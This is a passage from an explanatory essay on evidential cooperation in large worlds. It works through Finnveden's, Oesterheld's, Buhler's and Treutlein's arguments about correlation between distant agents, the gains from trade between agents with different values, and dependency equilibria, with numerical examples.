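Finnveden then asks which evidence an EDT agent should pay for. In the circle with $3 payments, he adds three buttons that cost 10 cents each. One reveals whether Alice's *d* over Bob is really 1 or 0, another does the same for Bob's over Carol, and another for Carol's over Alice. Each agent initially gives the two values equal probability, and the three answers are independent. Alice chooses a complete policy in advance:

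| Alice's policy | Expected payment | Expected receipt | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send to Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Check her influence on Bob, and send if it is real | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Check Carol's influence on her, and send if it is real | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

It is a bad idea for Alice to check her own influence on Bob, because Bob would then probably check his influence on Carol, and half the time he would find none and send nothing. If Alice instead checks Carol's influence on her, Bob's corresponding policy is to check Alice's influence on him. Then, whenever her choice affects his, he finds that influence and sends the money.

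Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent should look for evidence about who can influence her, and care about her influence on others only to the extent that it is related to their influence on her. He calls this result "quite wild" and still finds it puzzling. It seems less strange when both sides are in the same position. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and their mutual *d* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. Without more information, each loses an expected 10 cents by paying. If both check first and pay only when *d* is 0.5, each gains an expected 25 cents minus the cost of checking.

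If Alice thinks the chance of the higher value is 10 percent while Bob still thinks it is 50, both can still gain from checking. They can gain more by also betting on their disagreement, with Alice paying if the value is high and Bob paying if it is low. Before the cost of checking, the bet raises Alice's expected gain from 5 to 17 cents and leaves Bob's at 25. Finnveden suspects that this requires different priors and not just different information, because agents with a common prior who know each other's opinions shouldn't keep disagreeing.

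Finnveden sets prediction aside by assumption, and these results depend on that assumption. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a player has good reason to find out how accurate the predictor is. Finnveden also assumes that the only source of correlation is the agents' belief that they might be following similar algorithms and so take corresponding actions. He doubts that his results would hold for arbitrary priors with unjustified correlations, so he relies on some standard for what justifies a prior.

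The buttons can represent two kinds of discovery. One is learning which algorithm Bob runs, which is an ordinary fact. The other is learning what Alice would conclude about *d* after more thought, when she already has all the information she will get about both algorithms. Finnveden expects the second kind to cause problems for standard probability theory. The subjectivity argument is also strongest for this kind, since different agents might reach different conclusions however long they reflected.

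### Choosing a successor

An agent who can decide how her future self or a replacement will act has to consider whose dependence matters. In another of Finnveden's cases, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Each player can pay $1 to send the other $10. One program always defects. The other is updateless and evidential, and uses the prior of the person who chose it. Alice is sure that two updateless programs would act alike, and she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob chooses the updateless one. But she thinks her own choice is no evidence about which program Bob chooses or what it does.

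If Alice chooses the updateless program, it will cooperate, because it calculates that cooperating is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. From Alice's point of view, this wastes a dollar, since her choice of program doesn't make Bob's program any more likely to cooperate, so she chooses the program that defects. Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent wants her successor to help the agents she was correlated with when she chose it, not those the successor is correlated with. So although updatelessness can protect cooperation from unwelcome information, an EDT agent doesn't always have reason to become updateless in the usual sense.

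She also wants her successor to keep learning about whom to help, but it must not treat her own choice as known when it estimates how much others could influence that choice. If it did, it would always estimate their influence as zero and help nobody.

An agent who can't bind her later self has less reason to investigate, because her later self will act on the dependence that exists then, while she cares only about the dependence that exists now. She should spend resources on evidence only if it bears on both, for example if it would show that Carol can influence her today and will still be able to tomorrow.

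## Which distant agents each ground connects

A large universe contains agents who resemble you in some respects and not in others, and the three grounds disagree about which of them your choice is evidence about. Four examples bring out the differences. All four agents live too far away for any contact with you:

- an exact copy of you in a different situation
- an alien whose mind is built quite differently from yours, but who faces the same choice and decides it for the same reasons
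- an observer who has seen and heard everything you have, but decides in an unrelated way
- a near-copy who reasons as you do but has opposite values

Is your choice evidence about theirs?

| | Shared reference class | Population size | Similar source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copy, different situation** | Only if the class covers both situations | Only if cooperation in its situation varies with size | Depends on how the program responds to the difference |
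| **Alien, same reasons** | Yes, if the class is everyone who faces the choice | Yes, if cooperation varies with size | Yes if one compares reasons, no if one compares code |
| **Same observations only** | No, although it may belong to the class | Only about how many there are | No |
| **Near-copy, opposite values** | Yes, if the class ignores values | As for the alien | Yes, if the values are separate from the reasoning |

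Identical code doesn't guarantee a link to the exact copy, because the copy's program receives a different input. Suppose you both run a program that cooperates in the donation game whenever each cooperator's gift is above a certain amount. You think the amount is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $4. Your letter offers the usual gift of $2. If your copy's letter offers $3, the copy is certain to cooperate if you do and has an even chance of cooperating if you don't, so *d* is 0.5. If its letter offers 20 cents, the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0, so *d* is 0.1. The sampling argument doesn't guarantee a link either. A class of people who face your choice excludes the copy, and a wider class that includes it establishes a link only if you have some view about how cooperation in the two situations is related.

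The reference class does better with the alien. The alien faces the same choice as you, so with a uniform prior and no other observations, *d* is 1/3, as for any other member of the class. Your program and the alien's would have nothing in common if compared line by line. But if the same argument settles both choices, and you haven't yet worked out which act it supports, *d* is close to 1. It is hard to know, though, whether the alien decides for the same reasons as you.

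The observer is the opposite case. The smallest reference class in SSA contains exactly the agents who share your information, so the observer belongs to it more clearly than the alien does. But *d* is zero if you know that the observer decides in an unrelated way, because the sampling argument requires that nothing you know distinguishes you from the other members of the class.

Your choice can still be evidence about how many such observers exist. Suppose random events in these observers' brains settle their choices, though it feels to them like deliberation, and half of them cooperate. Two possible worlds are initially equally likely, and each contains 10 people who do reason, all of whom cooperate. The small world also contains 10 of these observers, and the large one contains 1,000. If you can't tell from the inside which kind of agent you are, then under SSA the large world has a probability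 of 0.40 if you cooperate and 0.66 if you defect. Defecting is evidence that there are more of these observers, but each of them has an even chance of cooperating whatever you do.

Whether you and a near-copy act alike depends on how the acts are described. Suppose you want more forests and it wants fewer. If each of you pursues only your own goal, you plant trees and it fells them. Those are opposite actions, but you have both made the same choice not to cooperate, because neither of you helps the other's cause. If your shared program treats values as one more input, and a separate part of it decides whether to help others, *d* may be close to 1. If values affect how an agent reasons about helping others, *d* may be much lower. Most of the disagreement about ECL concerns near-copies like this one.

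### Partners who want something different

Correlation alone doesn't give an agent a reason to change what she does. Oesterheld notes that if all the agents correlated with you share your values, you should mostly act as you would have anyway. The exception is coordination, such as when agents with the same goal would do better by dividing up the work.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes the exchange that ECL makes possible. You shift $1 from something only you value to something that all the correlated agents value, and they do the same. If there are 1,000 of you, each takes $1 from a private cause, and the common cause gets $1,000. But if all 1,000 have the same values, they all value the "private" cause too. The exchange then moves $1,000 from one shared cause to another, so you have no reason to make it unless you already preferred the second cause.

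Exactly opposite values leave nothing to trade either, because whatever one agent gains the other loses. Values that are merely different can have the same result. Oesterheld imagines two monarchs in separate universes, each with 100 tons of steel. The queen wants as many paperclips as possible and the king as many staples. Each ton that one monarch uses for the other's goal is a ton less for their own, so they can't both gain by cooperating. Oesterheld thinks such cases are rare, because most resources serve some goals better than others and many goals are compatible.

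A near-copy who opposes you on one question may still be a good partner if you agree on another. Suppose you both value scientific knowledge, and each of you has 10 units to spend on either research or your dispute. If you both spend on the dispute, your efforts cancel out and neither of you gains anything. If you both spend on research, you produce 20 units of knowledge and the dispute is unchanged. Treutlein mentions that ECL might make campaigning for one's own moral views less worthwhile for this reason.

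Oesterheld also requires that a partner care about the state of the world, including regions she will never reach, and not just about her own acts or experiences. Others must be able to find out roughly what she values and have some way to promote it. He illustrates the last requirement with an invented species, the Namuhs, who think a great deal about this kind of cooperation but care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, so we cannot help them, however strongly their decisions correlate with ours.

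### Oesterheld's case for correlation across values

Oesterheld begins with near-copies playing a donation game. One player has lost a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third received the letter in a different typeface. He argues that such differences can accumulate without weakening the correlation much, as long as they don't affect anyone's reasoning. On this view, the correlation depends on whether two agents think alike about the choice at hand.

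He then considers the objection that we might be correlated only with very close copies, which would mostly share our values and so have little to trade with us. He doubts that correlation is so limited, because a decision theory is compatible with many kinds of minds. Two agents can both follow EDT while using different methods to estimate probabilities and wanting entirely different things. He grants that firm conclusions are difficult without an agreed decision theory.

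Another objection is that agents with the right decision theory might all arrive at the right moral values, which would also leave them with nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that decision theories are about how to achieve goals, not which goals to have. He describes a donation game among 20 sadists who enjoy only torture and whose winnings are hours to spend torturing someone. If their decisions are similar enough, each of them should cooperate to get more hours, although it would be morally better if they all defected. He also cites the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter in decisions but have considerably different values.

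The example of the sadists shows that any values can be combined with any decision theory, but not how often each combination occurs. Even if every combination existed somewhere, a correlation between values and ways of deciding would weaken ECL. Oesterheld accepts that such correlations may exist in practice but thinks they are very unlikely to be strong enough to matter much. He also leaves open whether cooperators would form clusters, with each agent mainly helping those it is most correlated with. He says this question is especially relevant if agents with the same values are the most strongly correlated.

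Oesterheld is more confident that negative correlations are not a serious problem. If you thought that 0.1 percent of the evolved agents who have considered this kind of cooperation decide in favour of it, and then learned that one of them, picked at random, did so, you would presumably raise your estimate a little. If that agent were negatively correlated with the rest, you would have to lower it. A few agents may reason as you do and then do the opposite, but Oesterheld sees no reason for evolution to produce many of them.

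Oesterheld argues that agents would not benefit from making themselves negatively correlated with others in the hope of defecting while everyone else cooperates. To do the opposite of what others do, an agent would have to find out what they do, and it would then have to cooperate whenever they defected. An agent who is uncorrelated with the others can defect without changing itself. An agent who is positively correlated with them has to expect that if it makes this change, they will too. He compares the plan to promising to state the 100th digit of π and then saying "6" in order to make the digit a 6.

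These replies deal well with deliberate opposition. Together with the limit on negative covariance in large groups, they make it hard to believe that cooperating would lead most distant agents to defect. They give less support to the claim that the positive correlations extend to agents with other values.

### Buhler's three conditions

Jim Buhler argues that two agents need much more in common than a decision theory. In *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), he calls two agents *decision-entangled* if one agent's choice is evidence about the other's, and proposes three conditions for this:

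- Their decision theories are compatible.
- They process evidence similarly, so that similar information leads them to similar beliefs.
- The evidence they have received is compatible.

The first condition doesn't require a decision theory that favours cooperation. Two exact copies who follow CDT are entangled, since both defect and neither could have cooperated unless the other did too, although they ignore this when deciding. The second and third conditions are needed because two evidential reasoners can still disagree about whether they are entangled. If John thinks he and Arif are entangled but Arif thinks they aren't, John cooperates and Arif defects, even though both follow EDT correctly.

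A commenter on Buhler's post objected that only the agents' beliefs matter. Suppose Alice and Bob have different evidence and process it differently, but happen to reach the same beliefs, including the belief that they share their beliefs and decision procedure. The commenter argued that both should then cooperate. Buhler replied that two agents don't become linked just because they think they are. If Bob were really CooperateBot, Alice could believe in the link and cooperate, but Bob would have cooperated even if she had defected.

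The reply shows that a belief in entanglement can be false, but it changes the example, because the commenter's Bob uses Alice's decision procedure and CooperateBot doesn't. If Alice and Bob do apply the same procedure to the same beliefs, it recommends the same thing to both, and the only open question is what it recommends. How an agent processes evidence still matters in practice. The commenter grants that agents will usually need similar evidence and similar ways of handling it to reach the right beliefs, and an agent who can't observe the other's beliefs has to estimate how likely the other is to have them.

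Buhler treats two agents as either entangled or not, but his account still applies when an agent is unsure which is true. In an *Appendix* to the post, he calculates how confident Alice must be that she is entangled with the other player before she should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. With these payoffs, she should cooperate if she gives entanglement a probability above 1/3. This is the mixture model again, with her probability of entanglement in place of the overlap *s*.

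If the lone defector gets 5 instead, the threshold also depends on Γ, the probability that Bob cooperates when the two are not entangled. She should cooperate when her probability of entanglement exceeds (Γ + 1)/(Γ + 3), which lies between 1/3 and 1/2. With a payoff of 4, the threshold doesn't depend on Γ because each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the donation game.

### Shared origins and shared values

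Buhler used these conditions to argue against acting on ECL in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023). He accepts that people should in theory cooperate with distant agents they are entangled with, but he doubts that anybody can tell what those agents value.

Buhler thinks that entanglement usually comes from a shared origin, such as the same genes, experiences or mental architecture. Suppose Alice has just eaten lunch and plays two prisoner's dilemmas, one against her pre-lunch self and one against a randomly chosen alien who accepts the case for cooperation. She is surely more likely to be entangled with her earlier self. Buhler compares this to finding two animals that look and behave exactly alike, which are more likely to share an ancestor than to have evolved separately.

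The same genes and experiences also influence what an agent values, so a distant agent's entanglement with Alice is evidence that it wants roughly what she wants. Buhler concludes that the values of the agents entangled with Alice are not representative of those of cooperators in general. Some may still have other values, but only a few specific histories could have given them both those values and their entanglement with Alice. To know whom to help, she would have to predict which values those histories produce, and Buhler thinks that someone who tries is more likely to waste resources than to gain from a trade.

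Buhler's argument rests in part on entanglement being fragile. He thinks that Alice's beliefs might differ depending on her mood or on who first tells her about an argument, so two versions of her on different days might not be entangled at all. When he posted the essay, he warned that it didn't necessarily reflect his current views, and according to a 2023 note, it states them more strongly than he held them.

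DiGiovanni's version, which Buhler considers better than his own, has the same target. DiGiovanni argues that ECL may give no practical guidance to humans or early AI systems, and probably none to advanced superintelligences either. In the model of decision-making he sketches, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. In a comment introducing the post, he wrote that the argument "basically holds up", although he thought other questions were more important. He is also generally sceptical of treating oneself as an algorithm that runs in many places rather than as the particular person deciding. Someone who shares that doubt can't assume that a distant agent with the same decision theory is linked to her, and has to ask how much evidence her own choice gives about that agent.

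Values could have such an effect by influencing which arguments an agent examines, or how hard it looks for flaws in an argument that would greatly set back its cause if accepted. In the mixture model, an agent with your values would then have a higher probability *s* of running your computation than an agent with other values, even if both follow the same decision theory.

A defender of ECL can reply that a shared origin leaves plenty of room for disagreement about values. Humans share most of their genes, and people with the same culture and much the same education can still care about very different things, as Yudkowsky and Tomasik do. If we are most correlated with distant agents whose history is like ours, many of them may differ from us in the ways people on Earth differ from each other. Their values would then also be easier to guess than those of a random alien.

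Another reply starts from Oesterheld's rule that a choice made for some reason is no evidence about agents who don't recognize that reason. If Alice cooperates because an abstract argument convinces her, her choice is evidence about others who have considered the argument, and the lunch example doesn't show that they must want what she wants. This reply works only if the argument alone convinces her. If she accepts it because of a prior intuition from her upbringing, the other agent must share that intuition too, and Buhler's worry applies again.

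Oesterheld describes two ways the values of evolved agents might be distributed, which affect how precisely an agent must know whom to help. The values might lie in small clusters with empty space between them, so that a slight error would benefit nobody. Or they might fill a fairly compact region, so that an agent who aims roughly at the middle and misses still helps somebody, though not quite the cooperators she had in mind. He expects the spaces between human value systems to be partly filled, since religions and political movements could easily have combined their ideas differently, and in a large enough universe they have. This answers only part of the objection, because Alice benefits only if the agents she ends up helping include some who are entangled with her or are linked to such agents by a chain of help.

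A large number of distant agents doesn't by itself make a tiny correlation with those who have other values enough. Buhler mentions that the gains could be large if the number of entangled agents is enormous or infinite, but a larger universe also contains more agents who share your values and make the same sacrifice as you, so their losses grow along with the gains.

### What Treutlein's model adds

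Treutlein formalizes this comparison in a model of *n* players, each in a separate universe. Each player has a *type*, which consists of her values and her opportunities to promote her own and others' values. Players don't know each other's types, so a player of type *t* assigns every other player a probability of having each type, and every player's acts contribute separately to what the type-*t* player values.

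When *n* is large, what a player does in her own universe has almost no effect on her total, which comes nearly all from others. A compromise is then worth joining if

(the sum, over all other types, of the probability of that type × what one such player's cooperation gains you) ≥ (the probability of your own type × what one such player's cooperation costs you)

If you are certain that all the others have your values, the left side is zero and there is nothing to trade.

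One of Treutlein's examples has two types, which are equally likely and independent of each other. By cooperating, a player produces 2 units for each type. By defecting, she produces 3 for her own type and none for the other. Assume that players of the same type always do the same thing. Let *q* be the probability that a player of the other type cooperates given that you do, and *q*′ the probability that it cooperates given that you defect. The expected payoffs are:

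| Other players | If you cooperate | If you defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + *q* | 4.5 + *q*′ |
| 10 | 12 + 10*q* | 18 + 10*q*′ |

With one other player, you can expect at most 4 from cooperating and at least 4.5 from defecting, so defecting is better however strong the dependence is. With ten others, if the two types always choose alike, cooperating is worth 22 and defecting 18. For cooperating to be better in this case, the dependence on players of the other type, *q* − *q*′, must exceed 0.6.

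With *n* others, the threshold is 1/2 + 1/*n*, so it never drops below 1/2, even in an endless universe. In the donation game, the threshold keeps falling as the number of players grows. Nobody else in that game cares about your bank balance, so no other player's cooperation makes you worse off. Here, each player of your own type who cooperates produces 2 units for you instead of 3.

The fixed number 1/2 comes from the assumption that players of your own type are certain to act as you do. Let *d*(same) be your dependence on each of them and *d*(other) your dependence on each player of the other type. With *n* other players, cooperating is better if

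(*n*/2) × (2*d*(other) − *d*(same)) > 1

When *n* is very large, this holds whenever *d*(other) is more than half of *d*(same). So fragility alone is not an objection to ECL in a large enough universe. If details such as moods and lunches cut every dependence to a thousandth of its size, *d*(other) and *d*(same) would shrink by the same factor and their ratio would not change. Buhler's point about shared origins and DiGiovanni's about shared values are more damaging because they affect that ratio.

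The damage depends on how much there is to gain from trade. In this example, each cooperator gives up 1 unit for her own type to produce 2 for the other, so trade fails if players with your values are more than twice as correlated with you as players with other values are. In Oesterheld's example, an agent can produce 1 unit for herself or 100 for others, so trade fails only if players with her values are more than 100 times as correlated with her, assuming the two groups are equally large. The dispute is therefore partly an empirical one about how many such opportunities exist.

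Such opportunities often arise from diminishing returns, and they then become scarcer as an agent gives more. Treutlein examines a case in which two types of agents have equal resources, and the value they produce for a type is the square root of what they spend on it. Let *p* be the probability that a relevant player has the other type. A fair compromise between the types then has these results:

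| *p* | Share of resources each player gives to the other type | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/11 | 1% | 0.5% |

The gain shrinks quickly because, when *p* is lower, fewer players have the other type and each player gives less. Treutlein calls this the "double decrease". The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do when value grows with the logarithm of resources.

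To include correlation in the model, Treutlein divides each type into two subtypes. Correlated players follow an equivalent decision procedure, while uncorrelated players choose independently of them. An uncorrelated player does the same thing whatever you do, so only the types of the correlated players matter when you compare your options. He argues that the subtypes don't really make the model more general, because a player's beliefs about types can include the same information. The model represents partial similarity as uncertainty about whether another player is correlated.

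Suppose half of all distant agents have your values and half have others. If 2 percent of each group are correlated with you, *p* is 1/2 and the compromise raises the value you can expect from the correlated agents by 41 percent. But if 20 percent of those with your values are correlated with you and only 2 percent of the others are, then 10 out of every 11 correlated agents share your values. With *p* at 1/11, the gain falls to 0.5 percent, and you should spend 1 percent of your resources on the other group. ECL can still be true despite this tenfold difference in correlation, but in this case it barely changes what you should do.

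### Dependency equilibria

Treutlein's model also includes a test of whether a pattern of cooperation is stable among evidential reasoners. In a Nash equilibrium of an additive game like this one, each player pursues her own values in her own universe. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed an alternative, the *dependency equilibrium*, in which the players share beliefs about what everyone will do, and their acts may be correlated under those beliefs. The beliefs are in equilibrium if every act a player might perform has the highest expected utility for her, given that she performs it.

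When the players are certain to cooperate, probabilities conditional on defecting are undefined. Spohn's definition avoids this problem by using a series of beliefs in which every act has some chance and the chance of defection shrinks towards zero. In the example with ten other players, suppose that with a probability close to 1 they all cooperate, and otherwise they all defect, including the player deciding. Cooperating is worth 22 and defecting 18 however small the chance of defection becomes, so universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. With only one other player it isn't, because defecting is always better.

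Treutlein proves that every definite plan of action that leaves all players at least as well off as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. In the proof, each player believes that the others will all follow the plan if she does, and will all play that Nash equilibrium if she doesn't. Given these beliefs, no one can expect to do better by departing from the plan.

This makes the test very permissive. The theorem shows that cooperation among distant agents is consistent with evidential reasoning, but its proof simply assumes that the players hold the beliefs that support cooperation. Treutlein also assumes that all players share those beliefs, which he calls too restrictive for agents who have no way to arrive at a common view. If the players believe that their acts are independent, the only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria, in which nobody helps anyone else. Oesterheld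 and DiGiovanni could both accept the theorem, because they disagree about which beliefs an agent has reason to hold about agents with different goals.
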